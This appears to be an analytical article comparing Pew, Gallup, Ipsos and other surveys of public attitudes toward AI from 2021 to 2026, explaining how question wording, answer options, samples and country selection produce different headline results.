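| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular. The research company Ipsos found a similar jump in its international surveys. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share of people who told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous rose from 39% to 52% over the same period, although the countries surveyed have changed over the years.

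The American trend isn't perfectly consistent either. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) notes that Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", which may have sounded tamer than "artificial intelligence". But Ipsos found the same kind of jump with its own question, so wording probably isn't the main reason for the rise.

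The national figure for concern has barely changed since 2023, but only because age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The older group was much more worried than the younger one in 2023 but less worried by 2026. Excitement among adults under 30 has also dropped, from 25% in 2021 to 11%.

Concern also did not keep pace with awareness. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 26% of US adults had heard a lot about AI in 2022, 33% in 2023 and 47% in 2025. Awareness rose by 7 percentage points from 2022 to 2023 and by 14 from 2023 to 2025, while concern jumped in the first period and slipped slightly in the second. This suggests that hearing more about AI does not by itself make people more worried.

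### Do AI experts agree with the public?

In 2024 Pew asked AI experts and the American public many of the same questions. It looked for experts among authors and presenters at AI-related conferences in 2023 or 2024. The 1,013 who took part all lived in the US and said their work or research related to AI. The public sample was 5,410 US adults. Pew published the comparison in April 2025 and found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

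The size of the gap depends on the subject, as the figures reprinted by Stanford HAI show:

| Expect AI to have a positive effect on | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

The experts expected AI to help at work and in hospitals, but they were almost as pessimistic as the public about its effect on elections. They were less worried about jobs, with 39% expecting fewer over 20 years, compared with 64% of the public.

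The two groups largely agreed about regulation. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the same study, describes a "widespread lack of confidence" in the US government to regulate AI effectively and in companies to develop it responsibly. In both groups, more people worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

The experts' answers are better evidence about what AI may be able to do than about whether society will benefit. People who think AI is harmful are less likely to build a career in it, and some of the experts probably earn more when AI companies do well. Knowing how to train a model also doesn't make someone good at predicting the job market. The gap between the experts' answers and the public's therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much the public has misunderstood.

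Pew's global reports cover only the general public, so they can't show whether AI researchers in India or Greece disagree with their fellow citizens as much as American researchers do.

### Do other American polls find the same thing?

Roser compares Pew's 2026 result with four other recent US polls. All five organisations chose their respondents at random and found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap varied a lot. Pew found 52% mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited, a ratio of nearly six to one. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% chose harm while 34% chose good, a ratio of less than two to one.

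The middle answer probably explains much of this. In Pew's survey, 37% of Americans said they were equally concerned and excited, while nearly nine in ten of Quinnipiac's respondents chose a positive or negative answer. The negative share is about the same in both polls, but the positive share is 25 points higher in Quinnipiac's. Many people who give Pew's middle answer may therefore lean towards optimism when they have to choose. The questions also differ in substance, since someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel uneasy about it.

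A poll by Gallup and Bentley University also offered a middle answer and, like Pew, found that only 9% chose the positive one. An October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post measured how strong people's views were and found that 17% of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society, while 2% called it "extremely good".

None of these questions measures whether people have human extinction in mind. Quinnipiac asked about that directly in September 2026, and 38% of Americans said they were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 35% were somewhat concerned. Because the question was whether AI "could potentially" do this, someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could sensibly be somewhat concerned.

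Worry about AI is also common in both parties. Roser reports that in Pew's 2026 survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned. That seven-point gap is much smaller than the 18-point gap in 2025 on trust in the US to regulate AI.

### Why did Gallup and Ipsos reach different headlines?

Five days after Pew published its second global report, Gallup published one with a much more positive title, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). Gallup and Microsoft, which sells AI products, had surveyed people in 37 countries. In 34 of them, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the US, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

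Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the latest edition of its yearly AI Monitor, falls between the other two results. It reports that excitement and nervousness are almost equally common across 32 countries, often in the same people.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because the three organisations asked different things:

| | Pew | Gallup | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The increased use of AI in daily life | AI | Products and services using AI |
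| Answers | One choice: more concerned, more excited, or equally both | Yes or no to each of several feelings, such as happy, sad and worried | Agree or disagree, separately, that AI makes them excited and nervous |
| Who answers | All adults in the sample | Adults who have heard of AI | Mostly members of online panels |
| Countries in 2026 | 37 | 37, with about 140 planned | 32 |

Gallup chose separate yes-or-no questions after trying a question closer to Pew's. In late 2025 it interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK to test draft questions. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that one draft asked whether AI made people feel "more hopeful or more worried". Many participants didn't want to choose. One in India was "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and one in South Africa expected AI to replace workers in his industry but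 also thought it could make the world better.

Pew would probably record someone who is 70% worried and 30% hopeful as mainly concerned, and its results would not show the hope. Gallup could record both feelings. Pew's surveys show that more people lean towards concern than towards excitement, so its results leave out more hopes than worries. Counting everyone's weaker feeling therefore adds more to the positive side.

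Pew's and Gallup's results can be far apart, as they are in Canada. In Pew's 2025 survey, 45% of Canadians were mainly concerned, 45% were equally concerned and excited, and only 9% were mainly excited. Gallup also found a lot of worry there, but Canada isn't one of the three countries where negative feelings were more common than positive ones. Suppose that everyone who gave Pew's middle answer would report both a positive and a negative feeling to Gallup. Even if nobody who was mainly excited reported a negative feeling, more than 80% of the mainly concerned would have to report a positive feeling as well as a negative one for positive feelings to be more common.

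Mixed feelings alone seem unlikely to explain that, so other differences probably matter too. Pew asks about AI's growing role in daily life, and people can like a chatbot they use while disliking the spread of AI into schools and call centres. The list of feelings also matters, because "worried" is a more natural response to AI than "sad", and a different list could change whether positive or negative feelings are more common.

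Surveys also differ in how they describe AI. In test interviews, Gallup found that an abstract definition, about computers doing things that usually require human thinking, confused people more than it helped. Gallup instead mentions uses such as writing text and answering questions, and names tools familiar in each country. Naming a popular chatbot may remind people of useful experiences with AI, while Pew's more abstract description leaves them to imagine more for themselves.

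### Who answered, and where?

Gallup asks people how they feel about AI only if they have heard of it, while Pew also asks those who haven't, who made up about half of Kenyan adults in 2025. Gallup's approach avoids collecting opinions about something unfamiliar, but its results describe only people who have heard of AI. This probably also makes the results a little more positive, since people who have heard a lot about AI tend to be more excited about it.

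Ipsos's online panels tend to miss poorer and rural people in middle-income countries, and most members volunteered to join. Volunteer panels can produce very inaccurate results. In one that Roser cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel. Errors that large are unlikely for a question about AI, but Pew's face-to-face samples are a better guide to public opinion in countries such as India and South Africa.

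Pew and Gallup each surveyed 37 countries, but not the same ones. Gallup's results include New Zealand, Ireland, Malta and Egypt, where Pew didn't ask about AI. Gallup had no results yet for Germany or France, which are in Pew's survey. Ipsos covers several Asian countries that are enthusiastic about AI, including Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, that weren't in Pew's 2025 survey.

The choice of countries especially affects claims about the West. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". Pew's results only partly support this. The US, Italy and Australia were among the most worried countries in 2025, but so was Brazil, and Germans and Swedes were about as likely to be mainly concerned as Kenyans and Indonesians.

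Other surveys also find mixed feelings about AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, from a survey across 47 countries, reports that 68% of people were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both.

### Do 44% or 31% of Americans trust their government on AI?

Pew found in 2025 that 44% of Americans trusted the US to regulate AI effectively. Ipsos found that 31% trusted their government to regulate it responsibly. Timing can't explain the difference, because Pew interviewed Americans from 24 to 30 March and Ipsos ran its survey from 21 March to 4 April.

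Wording probably explains much of the difference between the Pew and Ipsos results. Pew counts everyone who has "some trust", which is a low bar. It also asks about "The United States" in a list of countries and organisations, while Ipsos asks about the government. An American who dislikes the president may still have some trust in the country. "Effectively" and "responsibly" are also different tests, since a government could write rules that work well but mainly benefit its friends.

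Pew's figure is higher in several other countries too:

| Country | Pew, 2025 | Ipsos, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 65% |
| Australia | 65% | 46% |
| Hungary | 56% | 33% |
| US | 44% | 31% |

Pew's figures aren't higher everywhere, though they should be if its question simply made it easier to express trust. Ipsos found that 61% of Argentines trusted their government on AI, while in Pew's survey more Argentines distrusted their country than trusted it. Pew interviewed Argentines in person and Ipsos relies on online panels, so they probably reached rather different groups of people.

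The two surveys differ by 13 to 24 points in each of the four countries above, but their overall figures almost match. Pew's median for trust in one's own country was 55%, and the average in Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* was 54%.

Stanford HAI highlights that the US had the lowest trust of any country in Ipsos's survey. That survey didn't include Greece, where Pew found that only 22% trusted their own country.

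### Pew's earlier global question

Pew had measured world opinion on AI once before, in 2019 and 2020, when it asked people in 20 places whether the development of AI had been good or bad for society. A median of 53% said good and 33% said bad. According to the subtitle of Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence*, majorities in most of the Asian publics took the positive view.

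The gap between that 53% and the 16% who were mainly excited in 2025 doesn't show that enthusiasm collapsed, because the two surveys asked different questions in different sets of countries. The earlier question was about AI's effect on society, while the later one is about people's own feelings and offers a middle answer. Someone could think AI is good for society, for instance because of its uses in medicine, and still be more concerned than excited about encountering it every day. Opinion may have become more negative after ChatGPT, as it did in the US, but Pew would have to repeat the old question in the same countries to find out.

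### How did the press use the reports?

American coverage of the 2025 report often began with the results for Americans. Axios' headline, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, fairly describes Pew's ranking, although Italians were equally worried and the survey covered only 25 countries. The article also says that 48% of "people" had little or no trust in the US to regulate AI, but that figure is the median of the countries' percentages, not a share of people.

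In *Désabusé et Méfiant*, Tangermann told readers of the technology site Futurism that much of the world was "growing deeply concerned" about AI. Pew's figures couldn't show that concern was growing, because the 2025 survey was the first to ask this question worldwide. They also couldn't show that concern was deep, because the question doesn't measure that.

In 2026, CGTN reported China's lead over the US and the EU in its headline, and Pakistan's The News International used its headline to ask whether people trusted China more than the US. Most of the difference between Axios's coverage in 2025 and CGTN's in 2026 came from the choice of countries, but someone who read both could easily conclude that world opinion had swung towards China.

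### Have the results influenced policy?

The AI Index, Stanford's yearly collection of data about AI, reprints Pew's 2025 medians for trust in the EU, the US and China and lists them among its main findings. It also wrongly says that trust in China "consistently received the lowest ratings across countries". Respondents in four countries trusted China more than either the EU or the US.

A citation in a government document would show that officials knew about Pew's results, but not that the results changed a decision. Politicians often look for polls that support what they already plan to do. Stronger evidence would be a proposal that officials changed after seeing the figures, with a record of their reasons. These surveys can't have influenced the passage of the EU's AI Act, because the EU had already passed it in 2024.

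Pew's trust question is also of limited use for drafting laws because it doesn't cover which rules people want. The Civic Health and Institutions Project, which surveys all 50 US states, came closer in 2025 by asking whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of Americans said not far enough, 27% said too far, and most of the rest weren't sure.
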